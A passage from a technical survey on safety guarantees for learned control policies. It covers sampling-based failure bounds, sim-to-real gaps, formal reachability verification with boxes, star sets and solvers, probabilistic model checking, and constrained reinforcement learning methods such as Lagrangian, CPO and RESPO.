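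No sample size fixed in advance is always large enough, because a crucial transition may be arbitrarily rare. Suppose a robot is stuck in a doorway and gets free with probability q per attempt. It eventually gets free with probability 1 if q is positive, and never if q is zero. Until the tester has seen it get free, the samples look the same in both cases, but a certificate exists only if q is positive. To have a 95% chance of seeing the robot get free, the tester needs about three million attempts if q is one in a million, and three billion if q is one in a billion.

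The same argument applies to the claim that a policy never fails. A walking robot that falls with probability one in a billion per step will produce the same test record as one that cannot fall, but it is certain to fall over an unlimited horizon. The argument does not affect claims that allow a small probability of failure over a finite horizon. Over 50 steps, the robot's probability of falling is at most one in 20 million, far below the tolerances that ordinary tests support.

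A known lower bound p_min on all nonzero transition probabilities restores the guarantee, because enough samples will then probably reveal every possible transition. Suppose a system has 100 states, and so at most 10,000 possible transitions under the policy, and the tester knows that p_min is 0.01. If the tester can start the system in any state, 1,215 samples from each are enough to find every transition with 95% confidence. Searching the resulting graph then shows, with the same confidence and no tolerance, whether the policy can reach an unsafe state at all.

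Learning a certificate takes more data, because the tester also has to estimate the probabilities accurately. Akshay and colleagues use the expected number of steps to the target as V. In the learned model, this falls by exactly 1 per step on average. If the estimated probabilities are off by η in total and the largest value of V is B, it falls by at least 1−Bη in the true system, so the certificate is valid if η < 1/B. If every state is at most D transitions from the target, it is enough that

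η < (p_min/2)ᴰ / D

For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, η must be below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The number of samples the theorem requires grows exponentially with D.

This condition is very conservative. In seven small test systems, the certificate from an approximate model was always valid in the true system, even though the condition 1−Bη > 0 failed in three of them. In one system with 100 states, the formula guaranteed only that V would rise by at most about 106 per step, but V actually fell by at least 0.96. Akshay and colleagues could confirm this because they had defined the true probabilities themselves.

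In continuous systems, L plays the same role as p_min, since both limit what sampling can miss. Like L, p_min has to come from outside knowledge, because transitions that never appeared in the data may be rarer than any that did. p_min may be known for a game with dice or a network that loses a known share of messages. A drone in gusty wind has no such bound, because gusts become less likely as they get stronger but never become impossible.

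### Sampling tasks as well as runs

A policy often has to work in different environments, such as cars with different brakes. Running many tests in only a few of them can be misleading. Suppose 1% of the cars in a fleet have defective brakes and always crash. A tester who picks ten cars and runs each 1,000 times has a 90% chance of picking only good ones. If the tester then treats the 10,000 crash-free runs as independent, the zero-failure bound is 0.03%, although at least 1% of the fleet's runs end in a crash.

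To bound the failure probability of one run in a new car, the tester can run each of many randomly chosen cars once and use the ordinary binomial bound. Further runs of the same cars do not count. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, answer a different question: in what share of new environments, which they call tasks, does the policy perform well enough over repeated runs? Their method goes as follows:

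1. Draw n tasks independently from the distribution of tasks, which may be unknown.
2. Run the policy m times in each task, and calculate a lower bound on its success probability there. The bound may be wrong with probability at most β.
3. Choose the required success probability and count the tasks whose lower bounds fall short of it.
4. From this count, calculate ε such that, with confidence 1−δ, the policy meets the requirement in at least a share 1−ε of new tasks.

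If all 1,000 runs in a task succeed, the lower bound on the policy's success probability in that task is 99.1% for β = 0.0001. If this happens in all 200 tasks, Schnitzer and colleagues' formula with δ = 0.01 gives ε = 7.1%, so the policy has a success probability of at least 99.1% in at least 92.9% of new tasks.

A simpler calculation gives a tighter bound. Any task that truly misses the requirement falls short in step 3 with probability at least 1−β. The tester can therefore apply the exact binomial bound to the number of tasks that fell short and divide the result by 1−β. If none of 200 tasks falls short, this gives an ε of 2.3%. Schnitzer and colleagues' formula is looser mainly because it divides δ by n+1 to allow for every possible number of wrong lower bounds.

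Tests of the method used simulated runners with varying mass and size, a navigation task with varying instructions, and a grid world with slippery bridges. The method's bounds were correct every time and mostly close to estimates from ten million runs per environment. With an unlimited horizon, the method requires that a run's score never fall as the run is observed for longer. A score for reaching a goal meets this condition but a score for staying safe does not, so a safety claim needs a finite horizon.

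The new task must also come from the distribution the tester sampled. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the transfer from simulated to real tasks for future work.

### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Several recent studies have run the same robot policies in a simulator and on hardware. The studies count failed tasks, such as a dropped cup, rather than safety violations, but they show how much simulated failure rates can differ from real ones.

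For *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm and its surroundings, then tested five policies in simulation and on the real arm, using 45 matched arrangements of household objects. All five failed more often on the real arm, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Other simulators overestimate failure. *SimFoundry* (2026) and *F4R* (2026) report policies that failed far more often in simulation than in reality, and in *DREAM* (2026) simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success for all but one combination of policy and task. The table gives examples.

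| Study | Task and policy | Failures in simulation | Failures on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Placing objects, language-model agent | 16% | 36% |
| Hickok | Placing objects, GR00T N1.7 | 44% | 76% |
| SimFoundry | Stacking dishes, π₀ | 66% | 0% |
| SimFoundry | Storing a marker, π₀.₅ | 80% | 40% |
| F4R | Hanging up a cup, trained on 50 demonstrations | 80% | 20% |
| F4R | Putting a cup on a coaster, trained on 30 demonstrations | 40% | 30% |

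The difference between two failure probabilities is never larger than d. A gap of 31 points therefore suggests that d is at least about 0.3, which makes the bound ε + d useless for any strict tolerance. Sometimes one wrong parameter causes most of the error, as with the worn brakes. Hickok attributes much of the failure on the plastic-bin tasks to a difference in weight: the real bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm pushed it out of place.

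These studies usually emphasise that simulation ranks policies correctly. Hickok's simulator ranked all five policies in the same order as the real arm did. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general manipulation tasks, and 0.74 when it included all tasks. A correct ranking helps developers choose between policies, but it does not support a bound on how often a policy will fail in reality. On the dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry*, the correlation was 0.88 although one policy failed 66% of the time in simulation and never in reality. Success rates also do not show how a policy fails. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, warns that two policies with the same rate can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical.

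A small number of real runs can correct a simulated estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with prediction-powered inference. In the basic form of this method, the tester estimates the failure rate from many simulated runs, then adds the average difference (real minus simulated) in outcomes over a few matched pairs of runs. The result has a valid confidence interval even if the simulator is biased.

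The number of real runs this saves depends on how often the paired outcomes agree. In Hickok's 225 pairs, 57 runs succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. With this much disagreement, the difference between the outcomes varies slightly more than the real outcomes do, so the basic correction would be less precise than using the real runs alone. Weighting the simulated results optimally would save about a fifth of the real runs. The correction is also weak for rare failures. In *F4R*, two policies put a cup in a bowl in all 20 of their real trials, but that limits the failure probability only to 14%.

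In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) base the guarantee entirely on data from the real environment. Before each policy update, they calculate an upper bound on the new version's expected safety cost. The bound is valid at every sample size at once, so they can check it as data arrive and stop sampling as soon as the policy passes. The error probabilities of successive tests add up to a finite total, so the guarantee covers an unlimited series of updates. A poor simulator cannot make the guarantee false, but it can increase the amount of real data needed. Even with a perfect simulator, showing a failure probability of at most 0.001 by counting real runs would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

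## Formal verification by set propagation, solvers and model checking

Formal verification computes with whole sets of states instead of simulating individual runs. It uses the equations of the environment and the weights of the network. A successful proof covers every initial state in the region and does not depend on a tolerance, a confidence level or a distribution of initial states. The computation required can grow very quickly with the number of state variables, the size of the network and the time horizon.

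### Pushing a box through the loop

Set propagation follows the definition of the reachable set step by step:

1. Enclose the start states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Calculate bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the box.
3. Apply the dynamics to the box and these bounds, and enclose all possible next states in a new box.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the horizon.
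5. Declare the policy safe if no box contains an unsafe state.

This is a proof because each box contains every state the system can be in at that time. The boxes are only enclosures because computing the exact next set is generally intractable for nonlinear dynamics with a neural controller (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026).

For the braking car, the first box covers gaps from 49 to 69 m and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s. In each step, the shortest gap falls by the distance the fastest car travels, and the highest speed falls by 0.4 m/s. After 50 steps, the box covers only speed zero and gaps from −1 m to 69 m, which is exactly the reachable set. This calculation takes a few hundred arithmetic operations and finds a crash that 1,000 random runs miss 78% of the time. If the initial speed is at most 19.5 m/s, the shortest gap ends at about 1.5 m, so the same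 calculation proves the region safe.

A box can overlap the unsafe region even if the overlap contains no reachable state, so the tester can check for a crash by running the policy from the suspicious start, here 49 m at 20 m/s. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes formal tools that use runs in the same way. The tool CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with sets, because ordinary simulation is not mathematically sound. Another tool, JuliaReach, found a violation in a twelve-variable aeroplane model with a controller by setting every uncertain start variable to its highest value. The violation came within seven control steps, and the analysis took two seconds.

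### Slack in the network's bounds

The braking policy always gives the same output, but a neural network's output varies over the box. Most networks in this field use ReLU units, and a unit is hard to bound if its input x can be either negative or positive. If x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, a common relaxation keeps only three facts about the output y:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

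When the input x can range from −1 to 3, the true output at x = 0 is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.75. This slack accumulates from layer to layer.

Suppose a network always brakes at 4 m/s², but the verifier can only establish that it brakes at between 3.9 and 4.1 m/s². With the initial speed capped at 19.5 m/s, the lower bound on the final gap is 49 − 19.5²/7.8, or 0.25 m, so the proof still succeeds. With braking bounds of 3.8 and 4.2 m/s², the lower bound on the gap falls to −1.03 m and the result is undecided, although no car actually comes closer to the obstacle than about 1.5 m.

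Analysing the network and the environment separately adds a larger error. Suppose a policy brakes at 0.2v m/s² when the speed is v m/s. Every car then loses 2% of its speed per step, so a range of 0 to 20 m/s shrinks to 0 to 19.6 m/s. Separate analysis gives a braking range of 0 to 4 m/s² but loses the link between speed and braking. It must therefore allow for a stationary car that brakes at 4 m/s² and a car at 20 m/s that does not brake, so the calculated range becomes −0.4 to 20 m/s. After 50 steps, the calculated range is 54 m/s wide, while the true range is 7.3 m/s wide.

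### Why boxes swell when they turn

Even with exact bounds on the network, a box grows when the dynamics rotate it. Suppose each step rotates a square with sides of length 1 by 45 degrees around its centre. After the first step the square stands on one corner, so the smallest upright box around it has sides of length √2. Each further step rotates the latest box and lengthens its sides by another factor of √2. After eight steps the box's sides are 16 times their original length, although the true set has made one full turn and is back where it started.

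Smaller steps make the problem worse. Rotating by an angle θ lengthens the sides by a factor of cos θ + sin θ, so a full turn in 360 one-degree steps makes them about 480 times as long.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls this the wrapping effect and reports that it often made errors compound rapidly when verifiers directly combined separate set computations for the network and the environment.

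### Star sets and emergency braking

A better shape avoids much of this growth. A star set describes states by a centre c, some direction vectors vᵢ and linear constraints on the coefficients αᵢ:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

The verifier rotates or stretches the set by multiplying the centre and the directions by a matrix. It leaves the constraints alone, so it doesn't have to enclose a rotated star in a larger box. The policy's output can also be written with the same coefficients as the state. In the example with proportional braking, the speed is 10 + 10α with α between −1 and 1, and the braking is 2 + 2α. The next speed is therefore 9.8 + 9.8α, which gives the exact range of 0 to 19.6 m/s.

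A ReLU unit whose input can be positive or negative splits the star into one part where the input is non-negative and passes through unchanged, and another where the input is negative and the output is zero. The result is exact, but the number of stars can grow with every unit and every time step.

In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) applied star sets to an emergency brake. They trained a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons in the driving simulator CARLA. For the proof, they replaced the simulator with linear equations for distance and speed, and with a second network that converts braking force into deceleration. At every step, the time to collision had to exceed the time full braking would need to stop the car, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding a crash.

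For a car starting at 97–97.5 m and 25.2–25.5 m/s, enclosures made of intervals or ordinary polyhedra became useless after two steps. The exact star method took 831 seconds to compute 50 steps. A faster version, which encloses all stars in one box after each step, took 104 seconds and gave almost the same sets. The car met the requirement for 60 steps, or four seconds.

Tran and colleagues then raised the initial speed until the verifier could no longer prove safety. With the obstacle 90–100 m away, the proof succeeded up to 26 m/s, but at 10–20 m only up to 4 m/s. By their formula, full braking from 4 m/s takes less than a metre. The controller may brake too gently at short distances, where no training episode started, or the enclosures may be too loose. An undecided result does not distinguish between these explanations.

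They also tested four cruise controllers with 60 to 200 neurons and divided the starting positions of the car ahead into ten ranges. The verifier proved the 100-neuron controller safe for all ten, but proved the 200-neuron controller safe for only five. Random simulation found no violation in the undecided ranges.

### Splitting and its cost

The usual way to tighten loose enclosures is to split the start region and analyse each part separately. Smaller boxes need less relaxation, because more ReLU units have inputs of only one sign. Splitting also reduces the absolute error from rotation. In the example of the turning square, dividing each side into 75 parts keeps the final enclosure within 0.1 of the true square, but requires 5,625 boxes. A system with three such pairs of variables would need about 180 billion boxes.

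Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits only the parts they have not yet decided. They can also split a ReLU unit's input range at zero, which makes the unit linear in each part. In the worst case the number of parts still grows exponentially.

Akinwande and colleagues extend branch and bound to the whole closed loop. Their tool, CLIPPER, puts the network and the dynamics at all time steps into one graph and can split the set of states at any step, as well as the start region. It estimates which split would tighten the bounds most. With 96 parts, allowing splits at any step gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times as tight as splitting the start region alone, and took up to 25% more time.

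### Competition results

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. Sasaki and colleagues ran all the tools on the same hardware. The table shows how long successful proofs took for three of the tools.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
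| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |

Verification has become much faster on some tasks. Tran and colleagues' ten proofs for their 100-neuron case took 51 minutes in total on a laptop-class processor. The cruise-control benchmark has the same requirement, start region and controller size, and immrax, the fourth tool in the competition, needed 0.12 seconds for it. However, the set of benchmarks that the returning tools could decide hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

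Difficulty does not depend on the state dimension alone. CORA verified the twelve-variable quadrotor in half a minute but could not decide the four-variable docking task. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's start region into 1,024 parts. Eight parts along each of the six variables that vary at the start would have made 262,144 parts and taken about ten days at the same speed. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the starting range of each of these six variables was cut to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

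The docking controller was trained with reinforcement learning and has two layers of 256 neurons. Its simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew very rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, which limits speed according to distance. This can't be the whole explanation, because CORA doesn't use the requirement to compute the enclosure.

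The way a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. Both navigation controllers have two layers of 64 neurons, but the robust one was trained on sets of perturbed states instead of single states. CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the other controller.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. CLIPPER produced a proof or a usable reachable set in 10 of 12 cases, and CORA, the next best, did so in eight. CORA was faster where a vehicle's heading rotates the reachable set. On a simple car model, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER, which describes its sets as boxes, took 79. No tool could verify the quadrotor or the docking task in this setting.

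### Exact answers about single decisions

A solver searches for a counterexample to the safety requirement. The tester writes the network and the negation of the requirement as constraints, and the solver either finds an input that satisfies them all or proves that none exists. A ReLU unit with input x and output y has two cases, y = x when x ≥ 0 and y = 0 when x < 0. Once a case is fixed for every unit, the problem is linear and easy to solve, but a network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N combinations of cases, and the full problem is NP-hard.

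This search can find failures that are far too narrow for sampling. The policy that stops braking at 19.005 m/s needs only three ReLU units:

a(v) = 4 − 800·ReLU(v − 19) + 1600·ReLU(v − 19.005) − 800·ReLU(v − 19.01)

Only four of the eight combinations of cases are possible, one for each straight piece of the function. A solver that looks for a speed with braking below 1 m/s² checks at most these four pieces, whatever the width of the band, and finds such a speed near 19.005 m/s.

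To verify whole runs, the tester can give the solver a single problem containing a copy of the network and the dynamics for every time step. A controller with 100 units then contributes 5,000 units over 50 steps. Two tools in Akinwande and colleagues' comparison encode the problem for such solvers, and they took 66 minutes and four and a half hours on the simple car model, whose controller has 500 neurons.

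A harder question is where all the unsafe decisions lie. Exact answers require counting or listing every violating region, which Marzari and colleagues describe as #P-hard, a class of counting problems at least as hard as NP-hard ones. Their survey compares four methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance task:

| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | 100% | 6,352 s |
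| PREMAP, using bounds on the region | 90.8% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe, using samples | 90.5% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe, using samples | 90.5% | 0.3 s |

ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times as fast as exact enumeration, but sampling explains only part of this difference. PREMAP was already about 500 times as fast because it stopped at roughly 90% of the region, and ε-ProVe was another 20 times as fast as PREMAP. The sampled methods also mislabelled a small share, with errors of 0.02% and 0.06%, while PREMAP had none. On a formation-flying task, the advantage of sampling was clearer. RF-ProVe found 90% of the unsafe region in 66 seconds, and PREMAP found 79% in 656 seconds.

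All these numbers describe single decisions, not closed-loop runs, so they do not show whether the system ever reaches the unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues note that no standard benchmarks exist for verification over many steps. For a proof of safety, the missing tenth of the region would matter more than the time saved, but a developer who wants to know where to retrain a policy may not need that tenth.

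### Model checking an abstracted environment

A probabilistic model checker takes a finite model of a system and calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Physical systems have infinitely many states, so the tester first has to group them. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this for controllers whose actions sometimes misfire:

1. Divide the start region into boxes.
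2. Split each box until the policy chooses the same action throughout each part. Bounds on the network's output show when this is the case.
3. Apply the dynamics to each part, once for every possible fault, and record the resulting box and its probability.
4. Repeat for the new boxes up to the horizon.
5. Work backwards from the unsafe boxes, always assuming that the system is in the most dangerous part of each box.

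The result is an upper bound on the failure probability for every start in a box, whereas sampling estimates the average, p. The braking car involves no chance after the start, and one corner of its start region is certain to lead to a crash. The bound for the whole region is therefore 1, although p is only 0.00025. Splitting the boxes with high bounds isolates such corners and lowers the bound for the rest.

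Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum and a cart-pole, each with a policy of three layers of 64 neurons. Every action had a 20% chance of executing twice. The analysis covered seven time steps, which for the cart-pole last 0.14 seconds at the usual 50 steps per second. The pendulum's model grew to about 225,000 boxes and took roughly 50 minutes, while the cart-pole's had up to 75,000 and took about 30 minutes.

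Predicate abstraction groups states by which conditions they meet, such as x + y ≤ 1, so it does not need to follow boxes through time. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) start with one condition, whether the state is unsafe, and calculate the worst-case failure probability in the resulting coarse model. If that probability is too high, they check whether the real policy can follow the dangerous paths. If it can't, they add conditions that separate the wrongly merged states and try again. The guarantee has no time limit, but the state variables must be integers.

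The experiments tested policies with two layers of 16 to 64 neurons on planning tasks such as stacking blocks that sometimes fall. With limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, the method found the worst-case failure probability to within five percentage points for 16 of 32 policies, taking between 18 seconds and 10.6 hours. Ten of those 16 had a worst-case failure probability of at least 95%, so the proofs mostly concern very poor policies. One of the better results showed that a policy with 64 neurons per layer had a worst-case failure probability between 17% and 19%, which took about two hours. General-purpose model checkers failed on every task except one.

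For a single start state, a tester could estimate the failure probability to within 2.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, from about 3,000 runs. Vinzent and colleagues solve a harder problem, because their result covers the worst start state and the worst outcome of every choice the model leaves open.

If the environment has few enough discrete states, no abstraction is necessary. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, query the policy in each state it can reach and build the model from its outputs, so the number of layers and neurons affects only how long each query takes. In a climbing game, the model had 40,960 states and the process took 22 minutes. Model checking showed that this stochastic policy eventually collides with a falling object with probability 1. Keeping only the most probable action in each state gave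 a different policy with a collision probability of 0, and its model had only 8,192 states and was much faster to check.

### What a proof depends on

A proof holds only for the model it is based on, and small changes to that model can reverse the result. In the 2026 competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified a pendulum controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds. immrax instead modelled the controller as reacting continuously, and found a run that violates the same requirement. Akinwande and colleagues also found a violation of this requirement in their discrete-time version of the pendulum. They report violations in discrete time for two controllers of a cart with a rotating weight as well, although all four competition tools had verified both controllers in continuous time.

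Safety results can also depend on assumptions about how people behave. In the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark, a network advises a pilot, who may choose among several accelerations. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but the aircraft comes too close to the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the worst one.

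Sampling similarly depends on its simulator, but it needs no equations, so it also works with a black-box simulator or even the physical machine. *RAVE* notes that earlier verification techniques require known transition dynamics and a deterministic policy, and proposes approximations for cases where these are missing. Gross and Spieker's method doesn't require a deterministic policy but still needs a model of the environment. Tran and colleagues had to build such a model and justified it by comparing its runs with runs in CARLA, so their proof about all starting states in the region depends partly on a sample of runs.

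Formal tools also support fewer kinds of policy. No controller in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Policies with memory are even harder to verify because the verifier has to determine which memory states can occur. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual enclosures may include impossible memory states and so produce false counterexamples. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are also hard to verify because their attention mechanism is not piecewise linear.

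When a formal check ends undecided, sampling can still bound the probability of a violation. A bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence requires 2,995 runs without a violation. In the docking task, each run lasts 40 steps and each decision takes 0.4 milliseconds, so those runs would take about 48 seconds of controller time. It would still be unknown whether some starting state in the region leads to a violation.

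## Safe policy optimisation and its use with sampling checks

Unlike checks and proofs, safe policy optimisation changes the policy by making safety part of the training problem. The developer still has to find out how safe the trained policy is, so several recent methods combine training with a check.

### Return, cost and budget

The standard approach is constrained reinforcement learning. At each step the environment returns a reward r and a cost c, for example 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that solves

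maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ) ] ≤ χ

Here E is the average over start states and chance events, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and χ is the budget the developer chooses.

Suppose the developer wants the braking car to brake more gently and lets training adjust the deceleration. Each crash has a total cost of 1, without discounting, so J_C is the failure probability p. With a budget of 0.001, the best policy brakes at about 3.92 m/s² instead of 4. Its failure probability is 0.001, four times that of the original policy. Training has solved the stated problem correctly, but it has made the car less safe because the original policy used only a quarter of the budget.

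If every failing run costs at least 1 and there is no discounting, the failure probability p cannot exceed the expected cost J_C. A budget below 1 therefore limits p, provided the policy actually meets it. With a budget of 5, p could be as high as 1, because every run could contain five unsafe steps that cost 1 each. Discounting also weakens the limit. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 43 adds only 0.65 to the run's cost, so a budget of 0.001 allows a failure probability of about 0.0015.

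Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cost budget is not enough for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions, and that finding a suitable χ often takes a lot of tuning. The constraint also applies to an average over all starts, so a policy can meet the budget and still be certain to crash a car that starts 49 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s.

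### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. After each batch of episodes, it updates the network's weights θ and the price:

θ ← θ + α · ∇(Ĵ_R − λ Ĵ_C)

λ ← max(0, λ + β (Ĵ_C − χ))

Hats mark estimates from the batch, and α and β are step sizes. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while it stays below.

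For the braking car, suppose each batch has 1,000 episodes and the budget is 0.001. A batch without a crash lowers λ, a batch with one crash leaves it unchanged, and a batch with more raises it. At the original deceleration, 78% of batches lower λ and only 3% raise it. So λ drifts down and the car brakes more gently, until batches average about one crash. Even then λ keeps moving, because 37% of batches contain no crash and 26% contain two or more. A common variant, PID Lagrangian, also adjusts λ according to the current excess over the budget and its trend, which damps these swings.

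### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to stay within the budget at every update. It replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations around the current weights, and chooses the change Δ that solves

maximise gᵀΔ  subject to  Ĵ_C + uᵀΔ ≤ χ  and  ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ξ

where g and u are the gradients of reward and cost. The matrix H measures how much Δ changes the policy's behaviour, and ξ limits that change, because the approximations hold only near the current policy. CPO then shortens the step until the estimates for the new policy satisfy the constraints. If no permitted step meets the budget, it takes one that only reduces the cost.

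The straight-line approximation can overshoot the failure budget. At 4 m/s², the car's failure probability p rises by 0.000625 for every 0.1 m/s² of lost deceleration. The approximation therefore predicts that p will reach the budget of 0.001 at 3.88 m/s², but the true value there is about 0.0016.

CPO has a proven limit on such overshoots. After an update, the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most √(2ξ) · γA/(1−γ)², where A is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With the typical settings γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.01, this limit is 1,400 times A. Even if A were only 0.001, the limit would be 1.4, which is too loose to be useful for a budget of 0.001.

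According to Ganai and colleagues, CPO and its relatives generally take a lot of computation, and the simpler Lagrangian method satisfies constraints better.

### Batches without a crash

Both methods estimate the cost and its gradient from training episodes. At the braking car's original deceleration, 78% of 1,000-episode batches contain no crash, so the estimated cost and gradient are both zero and the update follows the reward alone. In the other batches, the estimated cost is at least 0.001, which is at least four times the true value.

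A budget of zero does not solve this problem, because the constraint then forbids all failures but the batches contain no more crashes than before. Larger batches help, but the developer would need about 12,000 episodes per update for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

Many algorithms therefore also train a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of taking an action in a state. The critic lets later updates use information from earlier crashes and apply it to similar states. It still has to learn from crashes, either during training or in existing data.

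### Violations on benchmarks

Safety Gymnasium is a standard set of simulated robot tasks that return both rewards and costs. *SMC-ES*, by Curcio and colleagues, lists published results from 2023 for eight constrained methods on the benchmark's six speed-limit tasks. These methods are designed to limit average cost, and in 44 of the 48 combinations of method and task they kept it below 25, the usual limit on this benchmark. Only two combinations had an average cost of zero.

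More recent methods have lower costs but rarely reach zero. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to improve the safety critic. An earlier method, from *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), deliberately overestimates danger to make the policy more cautious. Bethell and colleagues object that this inflates the predicted cost almost everywhere, so it no longer indicates which direction is safer. Their critic adds most of the pessimism where its predictions are uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by how strongly a single sample would change the critic's weights. They also double the penalty where the predicted cost is above average, and correct the most uncertain predictions using nearby states where the critic is confident.

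The table gives the average cost per episode on four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with the reward in brackets.

| Task | Budget | No constraint | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 1.05 (6.57) | 1.02 (6.60) | 1.03 (6.56) | 0.96 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 5.36 (8.74) | 5.65 (7.54) | 5.28 (8.65) | 5.05 (8.84) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 9.50 (6.20) | 5.96 (5.12) | 5.57 (5.48) | 6.01 (6.38) |
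| CarButton2 | 5 | 10.30 (7.51) | 4.04 (2.48) | 6.49 (6.45) | 6.32 (7.69) |

Bethell and colleagues' summary figure of about 40% fewer violations fits only the two CarButton tasks, and only in comparison with the unconstrained algorithm. On the CarGoal tasks the reduction is 6–9%. On CarButton2, the new critic has a clearly higher cost than the standard one but earns three times the reward. Its main advantage is that it gives up almost no reward for safety. Its average cost still exceeds the budget on three of the four tasks.

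*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has stronger results. Its method, JointSAC, had an average cost of at most 0.03 in all 11 test environments. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, it averaged 0.02, while the Lagrangian method PPO-Lag averaged 4.11 and received slightly less reward. But if each violation has a cost of 1, an average of 0.03 still allows a violation in up to 3% of episodes.

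Violation counts are hard to compare across tasks. *CAPSULE* (2026) points out that a HalfCheetah episode continues after the robot topples or exceeds its speed limit, so one bad episode can add many violations. In other tasks, the episode ends at the first failure. *CAPSULE* also found that the Lagrangian method with the highest reward on the Hopper task got that reward by breaking the constraints.

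### Training on reachability

Reachability-based training asks whether a run will ever become unsafe, instead of adding up its costs. Ganai and colleagues define φ(s) as the probability that a run from state s reaches an unsafe state under the current policy. It satisfies the recursion

φ(s) = max{ 1[s is unsafe], E φ(s′) }

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. For the braking car, φ is 1 wherever v²/8 exceeds g and 0 everywhere else. The state 31 m from the obstacle at 16 m/s has no cost of its own, but φ is already 1 there. Averaging φ over the start states gives the failure probability p.

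The recursion passes information about a crash back to every earlier state on the car's path. However, it has more than one solution over an unlimited horizon, because setting φ to 1 everywhere also satisfies it. Multiplying the expected next value by a discount factor makes the solution unique but distorts the probabilities. With a factor of 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 43 steps gets a value of 0.65 instead of 1. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a compensation factor to its discounted recursion.

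Ganai and colleagues' method, RESPO, uses this probability to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. Let φ*(s) be the value of φ under the safest possible policy, V(s) the expected reward from s and V_C(s) the expected cost. For systems without randomness, the training problem is

maximise E[ V(s)(1−φ*(s)) − V_C(s) φ*(s) ]

subject to V_C(s) = 0 for every start from which a safe run is possible. From the other starts, training minimises the total cost and steers back to safety where it can. Suppose the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The policy must then brake fully from any start that would otherwise lead to a crash, and may brake gently from the rest. No unused budget is left to spend on comfort.

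An earlier method of this kind used the largest violation along a run instead of the total cost. Ganai and colleagues explain that this gives a weak training signal, because making the rest of the run safer doesn't change the largest violation. They prove that their own algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy, but only in the limit of training, and a developer has to use the network that exists when training stops.

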